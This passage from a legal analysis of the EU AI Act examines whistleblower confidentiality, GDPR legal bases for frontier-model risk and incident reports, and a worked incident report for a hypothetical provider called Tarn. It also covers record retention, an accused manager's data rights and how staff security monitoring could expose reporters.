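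The Commission's description of the tool doesn't say how many people have used it or what came of their reports. Under the Directive, member states send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities if the figures are available centrally, but the Commission itself doesn't have to provide such statistics. Ganz and Koch recommend that every authority publish anonymised figures on cases, outcomes and processing times. The AI Office has good reason to do so, because workers who expect no action are less likely to report. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, thinks the safeguards look promising but says it can't verify them in practice.

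### What binds the Commission to keep a name secret

Article 16 of the Directive forbids revealing a whistleblower's identity without explicit consent, with narrow exceptions. But it places the duty to ensure this on member states, and the Commission isn't one. AIWI therefore describes the AI Office's policy as a voluntary commitment to the standard that binds national authorities, and as the first such commitment by an EU body.

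A lawyer could argue that Article 87 turns the standard into a duty, since it applies the Directive to all reports of infringements and a regulation can bind EU institutions. But the Directive's Article 16 addresses only member states, even when another law applies it.

An older case provides a firmer legal basis for protection. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission in confidence about the company's anticompetitive practices. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify Adams. The Commission also learned that the company was thinking of prosecuting the informant, but didn't warn him. The Swiss authorities jailed Adams and convicted him of economic espionage.

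In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held that the duty of professional secrecy now in Article 339 of the Treaty covers people who volunteer information and ask for anonymity. An institution that accepts information on that condition must keep the person anonymous. The Court ordered the Commission to pay only half of Adams's losses because he had also been careless.

AIWI's word "voluntary" therefore understates the protection. Anyone who reports through a tool that promises confidentiality is in much the same position as Adams, and could claim damages from the EU if the Commission revealed their identity. Adams worked in Switzerland, so the duty of confidentiality doesn't depend on an EU employment contract, and the contractor in San Francisco could rely on it. The promise itself also has some legal weight, because the Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission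 can't depart from its own published rules of practice without good reason. The EU institutions' data protection regulation also protects the reporter's name.

But damages come after the harm. They took Adams more than ten years to win, and they wouldn't restore a career.

### Whether the company's lawyers could read the report

The Commission exposed Adams by handing documents to the company it was investigating, and a whistleblower could be exposed in the same way under the AI Act. Article 8 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation gives an accused company's outside lawyers and experts access to the unredacted file, and it doesn't mention whistleblowers.

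An insider's report could well be in that file. The Regulation doesn't define the file, but in competition cases the Commission's file includes every document it obtains during an investigation. Article 8(5) excludes "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission and other authorities. This phrase more naturally refers to the authorities' own papers than to an insider's report. If it excluded all confidential information, the special access for outside lawyers would have no purpose.

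Article 9(2) adds to the problem by treating people who volunteer documents as agreeing to this access. It does not cover a tip sent before the case opens, but it may cover an insider's later answers to the AI Office's follow-up questions. The Regulation would then presume the insider's agreement, even though the Office must ask for it under its own policy.

The Commission could refuse disclosure under the exception in Article 8(4), which covers documents whose disclosure would harm whoever supplied them more than it would help the defence. Retaliation is an obvious example of such harm. *Adams* supports using the exception for insiders, as does competition practice, where the Commission treats as confidential details that would identify an informant at risk of retaliation.

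How well this works depends on how the Commission uses the report. If the Dublin engineer's tip only prompted the Commission to demand Tarn's test records, it could build its case on those records and withhold the tip, since the tip would add little to Tarn's defence. If the case relied on the engineer's account, Tarn's lawyers would have a strong claim to see the report and question its reliability. The Commission might then have to choose between exposing its source and dropping the evidence.

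Outside lawyers are not allowed to tell Tarn what they read, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The technical experts who advise alongside them may know the engineer personally. Reporting anonymously from the start is safer, although the report's contents can still identify the engineer. Only four people received the message about the missing test, so if the engineer attaches it and Tarn finds out, Tarn will have just four suspects. The engineer might do better to describe the message and say where the AI Office could find it.

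### The critics and the Commission

Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* concludes that every member state still protects whistleblowers inadequately, more than six years after the EU adopted the Directive. It attributes this to gaps in national laws, patchy enforcement and too little support for whistleblowers. A 2024 Commission report, cited by Koivula and Koch, also criticised several member states over the scope of their laws and their measures against retaliation. AIWI's *Joint statement on EU AI Act implementation* urges the Commission to issue stronger guidance on whistleblower protection as member states put the Act into effect.

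In the months before August 2026, the Commission relied on confidentiality and on the areas the Whistleblower Directive already covered. The gap in the Directive's coverage has now closed for new reports. The Commission has also held a public consultation on the Directive's impact before deciding whether to revise it. These steps don't help people who work outside the EU or who report dangers that break no law. For them, the Commission still relies mainly on confidentiality.

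Transparency International opposes revising the Directive because it thinks the main weaknesses are in national laws and fears that governments would use a revision to weaken the Directive. This is probably right for the engineer in Dublin, who already has the rights that matter under the Directive and depends on Irish courts and authorities to enforce them. The employee in Munich would benefit from a revision that protected reports of serious danger even when no one had broken the law. The contractor in San Francisco would gain little from any change to the Directive, and would be helped more if Congress passed the Grassley bill and extended it to cover reports to foreign regulators.

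## Personal data in risk reports, incident reports and staff monitoring

Under the systemic-risk rules, providers may have to collect or send personal data, including users' conversations with a chatbot, accounts of people's injuries and names in insiders' tips. A tip about a missing safety test, for example, will probably name the manager who removed it. Article 2(7) of the AI Act keeps data protection law in force. Its two exceptions, for detecting bias in AI systems and for supervised test schemes called regulatory sandboxes, don't cover reports to the AI Office.

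The two sets of rules are usually compatible, because a provider can explain what went wrong without identifying anyone. They are harder to reconcile when the Code calls for random samples of test transcripts, and when a company's security logs could reveal which employee contacted the AI Office.

### Where personal data appears

Most of a Model Report describes software, but the random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation are the part most likely to contain personal data. Testers invent most of their prompts, but some use real conversations, and a model that browses the web during a test may copy a page about a real person. A model can also repeat personal details memorised in training. The Code that Zacherl reproduces lists "human uplift studies" among its evaluation methods. These studies measure how much a model helps people with a task, such as planning a laboratory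 procedure, and their transcripts record what volunteers typed.

Incident reports are more likely to involve identifiable people, because they concern the model's users and anyone harmed. To spot incidents, signatories monitor how people use their released models. Measure 3.5 lists "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs only as an example, so a company may choose a more intrusive method if the GDPR allows it.

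Even a model's weights may count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, concluded that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract that data. Commission evaluators who copy a model's weights may therefore also be copying personal data.

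### When the law requires disclosure and when it only allows it

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases for any use of personal data, including disclosure to a regulator. A provider reporting to the AI Office would normally choose between two of them. It can rely on a legal obligation if EU or member-state law requires the disclosure and the data are necessary for it. Otherwise it can try legitimate interests, for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give three conditions: the company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the data must be necessary to pursue it, and the rights and interests of the person concerned must not outweigh it.

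The choice matters because people can object to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interests, but not to a disclosure the law requires. If they object, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims.

| Use of personal data | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|
| Serious incident report | Legal obligation, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires it |
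| Answer to a formal request for information | Legal obligation under Article 91 |
| Model Report | Legal obligation for whatever the company needs to show compliance; legitimate interests for anything else |
| Documents that a company volunteers | Legitimate interests |
| Internal whistleblowing channel | Legal obligation if national law requires a channel; otherwise legitimate interests |
| Monitoring staff for security | Mostly legitimate interests, subject to national employment law |

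The Model Report is the most debatable row in the table, because a legal obligation has to come from law and the Code is voluntary. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks and to have some adequate way of showing that they comply, and signatories do this through the Model Report.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) take a fairly generous view of a similarly open-ended duty. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors but lets the platforms choose the measures. The Board accepts that this can be a legal obligation under the GDPR, provided the platform can show that its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. By analogy, a provider could rely on Article 55 to send a transcript that the AI Office needs to understand a dangerous test result, but not to send the name of the volunteer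 who typed the prompt.

Legitimate interests may be a weaker fallback than companies expect. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company like Meta can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in passing information to law enforcement, because doing so is unrelated to its commercial activity. A provider could reply that persuading its regulator that its product is safe is part of its business. This reply is convincing for evidence about the company's own model, but less so for a file about a suspicious user.

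The Board does accept legitimate interests as a legal basis for some voluntary work. EDPB (2026), a report on the public consultation on the DSA guidelines, records support for using this basis when platforms search for illegal content on their own initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed a similar argument for any personal data in the documents they volunteered about the summer's break-ins.

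### The Commission's duties

The EUDPR applies to personal data once the Commission receives it, wherever the person concerned lives. The EUDPR does not include legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing, so the Commission will usually rely on performing a task in the public interest. Its supervisory powers under the AI Act establish such a task.

The AI Office must hold no more personal data than it needs, keep the data secure, and report a data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. People can ask what it holds about them. It should normally tell people that it has received their data, but it may stay silent if telling them would take disproportionate effort, seriously undermine its purpose or break a duty of professional secrecy. If the AI Office sends a file to a national authority on its own initiative, it must show that including the personal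 data is necessary and proportionate.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces these duties. It can fine an EU institution that ignores its orders up to €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. Individuals can also claim damages. In *Bindl* (2025), the General Court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 because one of its websites had sent his IP address to the United States. These sums are small compared with the millions that a provider risks for breaching the AI Act, so the Commission's main incentive to be careful is probably that a leak would embarrass it and make companies trust it less.

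### Why incident reports may omit what Model Reports may not

Under Measure 9.2, a signatory redacts an incident report "to the extent necessary to comply with other Union law". Measure 7.7, which allows only national security redactions in Model Reports, has no such wording.

Measure 9.2 lets a company redact an incident report only as far as other EU law requires. A Californian privacy statute or a confidentiality clause in a customer's contract therefore doesn't justify a redaction. Neither does the Trade Secrets Directive, which is EU law but doesn't require anyone to withhold information from a regulator. The exception mainly concerns the GDPR, which allows a company to disclose personal data necessary for its report. A company can remove a victim's home address, but it can't cite privacy to avoid describing the harm.

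A Model Report must still comply with the GDPR even though Measure 7.7 has no similar wording, because a voluntary code can't override a regulation. If a name is irrelevant to the risk, the GDPR's data minimisation rule forbids sending it, whatever Measure 7.7 requires.

Companies can avoid most of the conflict by leaving names out when they write the report, so there are none to redact later. The AI Office will usually learn enough from a sentence like "The head of security approved the release." A job title may still identify someone, but the Office has a good reason to know who was responsible.

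Random samples are more difficult. If Tarn, the invented provider, replaces a real name in a transcript with "Person 1", a strict reader could call this a redaction. If it excludes every transcript that contains a name, the sample is no longer random, and the report would omit tests in which the model looked up or manipulated real people. Tarn would do better to design the test with invented people. The EDPB recommends considering synthetic data before collecting real data for AI training, and the same advice suits evaluations. If a test needs real data, Tarn could replace each name consistently, tell the AI Office, and keep the original for a limited time in case the Office has a good reason to see it.

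Replacing names doesn't necessarily make data anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the accounting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. The Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. Unlike Deloitte, the AI Office can demand further information from the provider. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that a website operator's records of visitors' IP addresses were personal data if the operator had legal means of getting the visitors identified. On that reasoning, the AI Office should probably treat a coded transcript as personal data, at least while Tarn still has the key.

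### One incident report, field by field

Suppose that on 3 November 2026 someone uses Tarn's model to find a flaw in a Belgian hospital's network and copies the records of about 3,000 patients. The break-in delays an operation, and one patient suffers lasting harm. Tarn learns on 6 November that its model was involved. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so Tarn's first report is due by 11 November.

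Tarn knows the account holder's name, payment details and IP address. Its logs contain patient records that the attacker pasted into the conversation. It also knows which of its engineers accidentally switched off a monitor the day before. The first seven of Measure 9.2's nine fields belong in the initial report, while the last two can wait until Tarn has investigated.

| Field | What Tarn writes | What it leaves out |
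|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 November, 02:10 to 11:20 | Nothing |
| Harm and victim | The hospital's name; about 3,000 records copied; lasting harm to one patient after a delayed operation | The patient's name, age and diagnosis |
| Chain of events | A user found the flaw with the model's help, entered the network and copied the records | Names of the hospital staff who responded |
| Model | The name and version | Nothing |
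| Available material | 41 conversations from one account, plus server records | The conversations themselves, since the field asks only for a description |
| Tarn's response | It closed the account, restored the monitor and informed the police | The account holder's name |
| Recommended action | Warn other hospitals that use the same software | Nothing |
| Root cause analysis | The relevant prompts and answers; an engineer had switched off a monitor by mistake | Patient details in the prompts, which Tarn replaces with labels such as "patient record"; the engineer's name |
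| Patterns | Six similar attempts from other accounts in October | Details that would identify those users |

The second field contains the most sensitive fact. Even without a name, the hospital could easily work out who the injured patient is, so the sentence is probably health data. The GDPR generally prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies, and a legal obligation alone isn't one. Tarn's best argument is that reporting serves a substantial public interest under EU law. But that exception requires the law to include specific safeguards for the people concerned, and Article 55 doesn't mention health data at all. Tarn could point to the confidentiality rule in Article 78, though a court might want something more specific. (If the patient had died, the GDPR would not have protected their data, although some member states' laws would.)

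Tarn leaves out the account holder's name because the GDPR restricts private companies' use of data about criminal offences, and the police need the name more than the AI Office does. The Office might need it later, for example to check whether the same person had attacked other hospitals with a competitor's model. It could then formally request the name, and Tarn would be legally obliged to answer.

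The eighth field takes the most work. The AI Office can't judge why the safeguards failed without reading what the attacker typed, so Tarn can't withhold the prompts and has to replace the patients' details in them one by one. An automated filter would help, but someone should check its output, because a rare illness or an unusual job can identify a person even without a name.

### Keeping records for five or ten years

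Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. If Tarn resolved the hospital incident on 1 December and filed its final report on the last permitted day, 30 January 2027, it would have to keep the report until at least 30 January 2032. Under Measure 10.1, it would have to keep descriptions of its model, evaluations and safety measures for ten years after the model's release.

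The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as the purpose of processing it requires. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database and forgotten to delete it. The Court of Justice held that keeping such a database longer than the tests required broke this rule. An AI company that kept old evaluation transcripts containing personal data out of habit would risk breaking it too.

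Measure 9.4 applies "without prejudice to Union law", so the GDPR can shorten the five-year retention period for particular details. Measure 10.1 has no such phrase, but it calls for descriptions rather than raw logs, and a good description of an evaluation rarely needs to name anyone. Measure 10.1's ten-year period also has some support in binding law, since Article 54 of the AI Act requires the EU representative of a non-EU provider to keep the model's technical documentation for ten years.

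Tarn can therefore keep its reports for the full period and delete names and original transcripts much sooner. It shouldn't delete them while the Commission might still open a case, because it may need the transcripts to defend itself, and the GDPR lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims. Since a vague possibility of future need would justify keeping everything forever, Tarn should set a review date and record why it still needs whatever it keeps.

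### What an accused manager can find out

Article 17 of the Whistleblower Directive applies the GDPR to companies and national authorities that handle whistleblowers' reports, and the EUDPR to exchanges of information by EU bodies. Recipients must not collect personal data that is clearly irrelevant to a report, and must delete any they receive by accident. If the Dublin engineer's report about the missing cyberattack test mentions that the manager is getting divorced, the recipient should delete that detail. The manager's role in removing the test is relevant, and so is the message that ordered the removal.

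The manager also has data protection rights. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data and any available information about its source. A company that receives someone's personal data from another source must also normally tell that person within a month. If the engineer had used Tarn's internal channel, these rules, applied literally, would have required Tarn to tell the manager about the report and who had sent it.

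The law avoids this result in several ways. The right to a copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, and a company can postpone informing the manager if doing so would seriously impair the investigation. Article 16 of the Directive protects the reporter's name and any information from which someone could work out their identity. The Directive's recitals encourage member states to restrict data protection rights where people might use them to identify a reporter. Italy, for example, has done so expressly.

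Tarn should therefore tell the manager what the accusation is, once this is safe, and withhold its source. That isn't always possible. Even with the engineer's name removed, a copy of the report would narrow the source to the four people who received the message, so a summary in Tarn's own words would be safer. The Directive also gives the accused a presumption of innocence and a right of defence, and the manager may need to question the engineer's account in a disciplinary hearing. Article 16 allows disclosure of the reporter's identity in an official investigation or court case where the law requires it and the requirement is necessary and proportionate, including to protect the accused's right of defence. The authority must normally warn the reporter first.

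The manager could also ask the AI Office for the data it holds. The EUDPR provides much the same right of access, but under the EDPS's 2019 guidelines on whistleblowing, EU institutions should not reveal other people's personal data when answering such requests. A separate risk is that Tarn's outside lawyers could see the report in the Commission's case file.

### How security monitoring could expose a reporter

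Frontier AI companies have good reason to monitor their staff, because anyone who can copy a model's weights could sell them or give them to a foreign government. The Code defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. Its examples include senior researchers and "disgruntled employees". Under its security appendix, signatories carry out background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test employees' integrity. They also install software on all devices and networks to detect suspicious activity, and set up alerts that are triggered when anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device.

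When someone prepares a report to the AI Office, their activity can look much like theft in this software. The Dublin engineer might open an old test file late at night, copy it to a personal laptop and visit a Commission website. If Tarn later learned that the Office knew about the missing test, it could search the logs for everyone who had opened the file. With only four people to check, this would probably take a few minutes.

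The law limits such a search, but not as clearly as it could. The GDPR forbids a company to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and searching for a whistleblower is hard to reconcile with preventing theft. The Directive requires penalties for hindering reports and for retaliation, but its confidentiality rule mainly covers people who already know the reporter's identity and doesn't expressly forbid an employer to try to work it out.

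In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter to the bank. They relied on British conduct rules for senior bankers, and the Code has no equivalent rules for AI executives.

Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't prescribe these methods, and Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace most of the listed ones with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. A company would therefore struggle to argue that the law obliges it to read its engineers' messages. It would normally have to rely on legitimate interests and show that less intrusive monitoring wouldn't work. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages. The Court held that national courts should check, among other things, whether the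 employee received advance notice and how far the monitoring went. National law may add further requirements. In Germany, for instance, a works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

A company can monitor staff to protect its model weights without creating a tool for identifying whistleblowers. It could exclude visits to its internal reporting channel and the AI Office's website from its logs, delete routine records after a few weeks, and require its data protection officer to approve any search for a named employee. It could keep alerts about the weights, since hardly any report to the AI Office would require a copy of them. Employees should still assume that their work laptop records what they do, and report from their own device.

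### Guidance and amendments still to come

The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, and they are late. Andrews reported in 2025 that the EDPS expected them by early 2026 (*Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS promised them "later this year" in a joint opinion. Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official in March who expected a draft within months (*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). Roccia wrote in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*). No draft seems to have appeared by early December.

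The guidelines may not settle much about systemic-risk reports. An EDPB legal officer quoted by Roccia listed transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics, but the discussion of risk assessments was about the fundamental-rights assessments that some users of high-risk AI systems must carry out. Providers of frontier models need practical examples, such as a Model Report sample that contains a real person's name. The EDPB's separate *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for feedback, may be more useful for deciding when a transcript is safe to keep.

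Lawmakers are also negotiating changes to the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Omnibus of July 2026. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states kept the existing definition in the position they agreed in October 2026. They want to add rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. An explanatory note by the Council of the EU describes a new Article 29a that would set out when a person is identifiable and have the EDPB issue an opinion. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a May draft that would give the EDPB's chair up to 12 months after the law took effect to request that opinion. Companies could therefore wait well over a year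 for an answer about coded transcripts.

The package also includes an exemption for "residual" sensitive data in developing and operating AI, according to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*. As described there, the exemption wouldn't clearly cover Tarn's sentence about the injured patient, because reporting an incident to a regulator is neither developing nor operating AI.

None of this is close to becoming law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should agree its position in February 2027, after which three-way negotiations can begin. A narrower change is further along. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, reports that Parliament voted in November to exempt companies with up to 1,000 employees from some GDPR record-keeping if they meet limits on turnover or assets. The Council must still give final approval.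 The exemption doesn't cover high-risk uses of data, so it would probably not help a company that logs millions of private conversations.

The proposal that matters most to whistleblowers concerns access requests. People can currently use these requests to gather evidence, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *FT v DW* (2023), where a patient wanted medical records for a possible claim against a dentist. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests that don't exclusively serve data protection purposes. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's systems affected their work. The study concluded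 that such information would become harder to get.

The change would both help and hurt the Dublin engineer. Tarn could more easily refuse a request from the accused manager that was really an attempt to find the source, but it could also more easily refuse the engineer's own request for the emails in which managers discussed the lost promotion. The engineer would probably lose more than they gained, because the Directive already protects a reporter's identity. The Directive also makes the employer justify the harm, which reduces the need for those emails, but the engineer could challenge Tarn's explanation much more effectively after seeing them.
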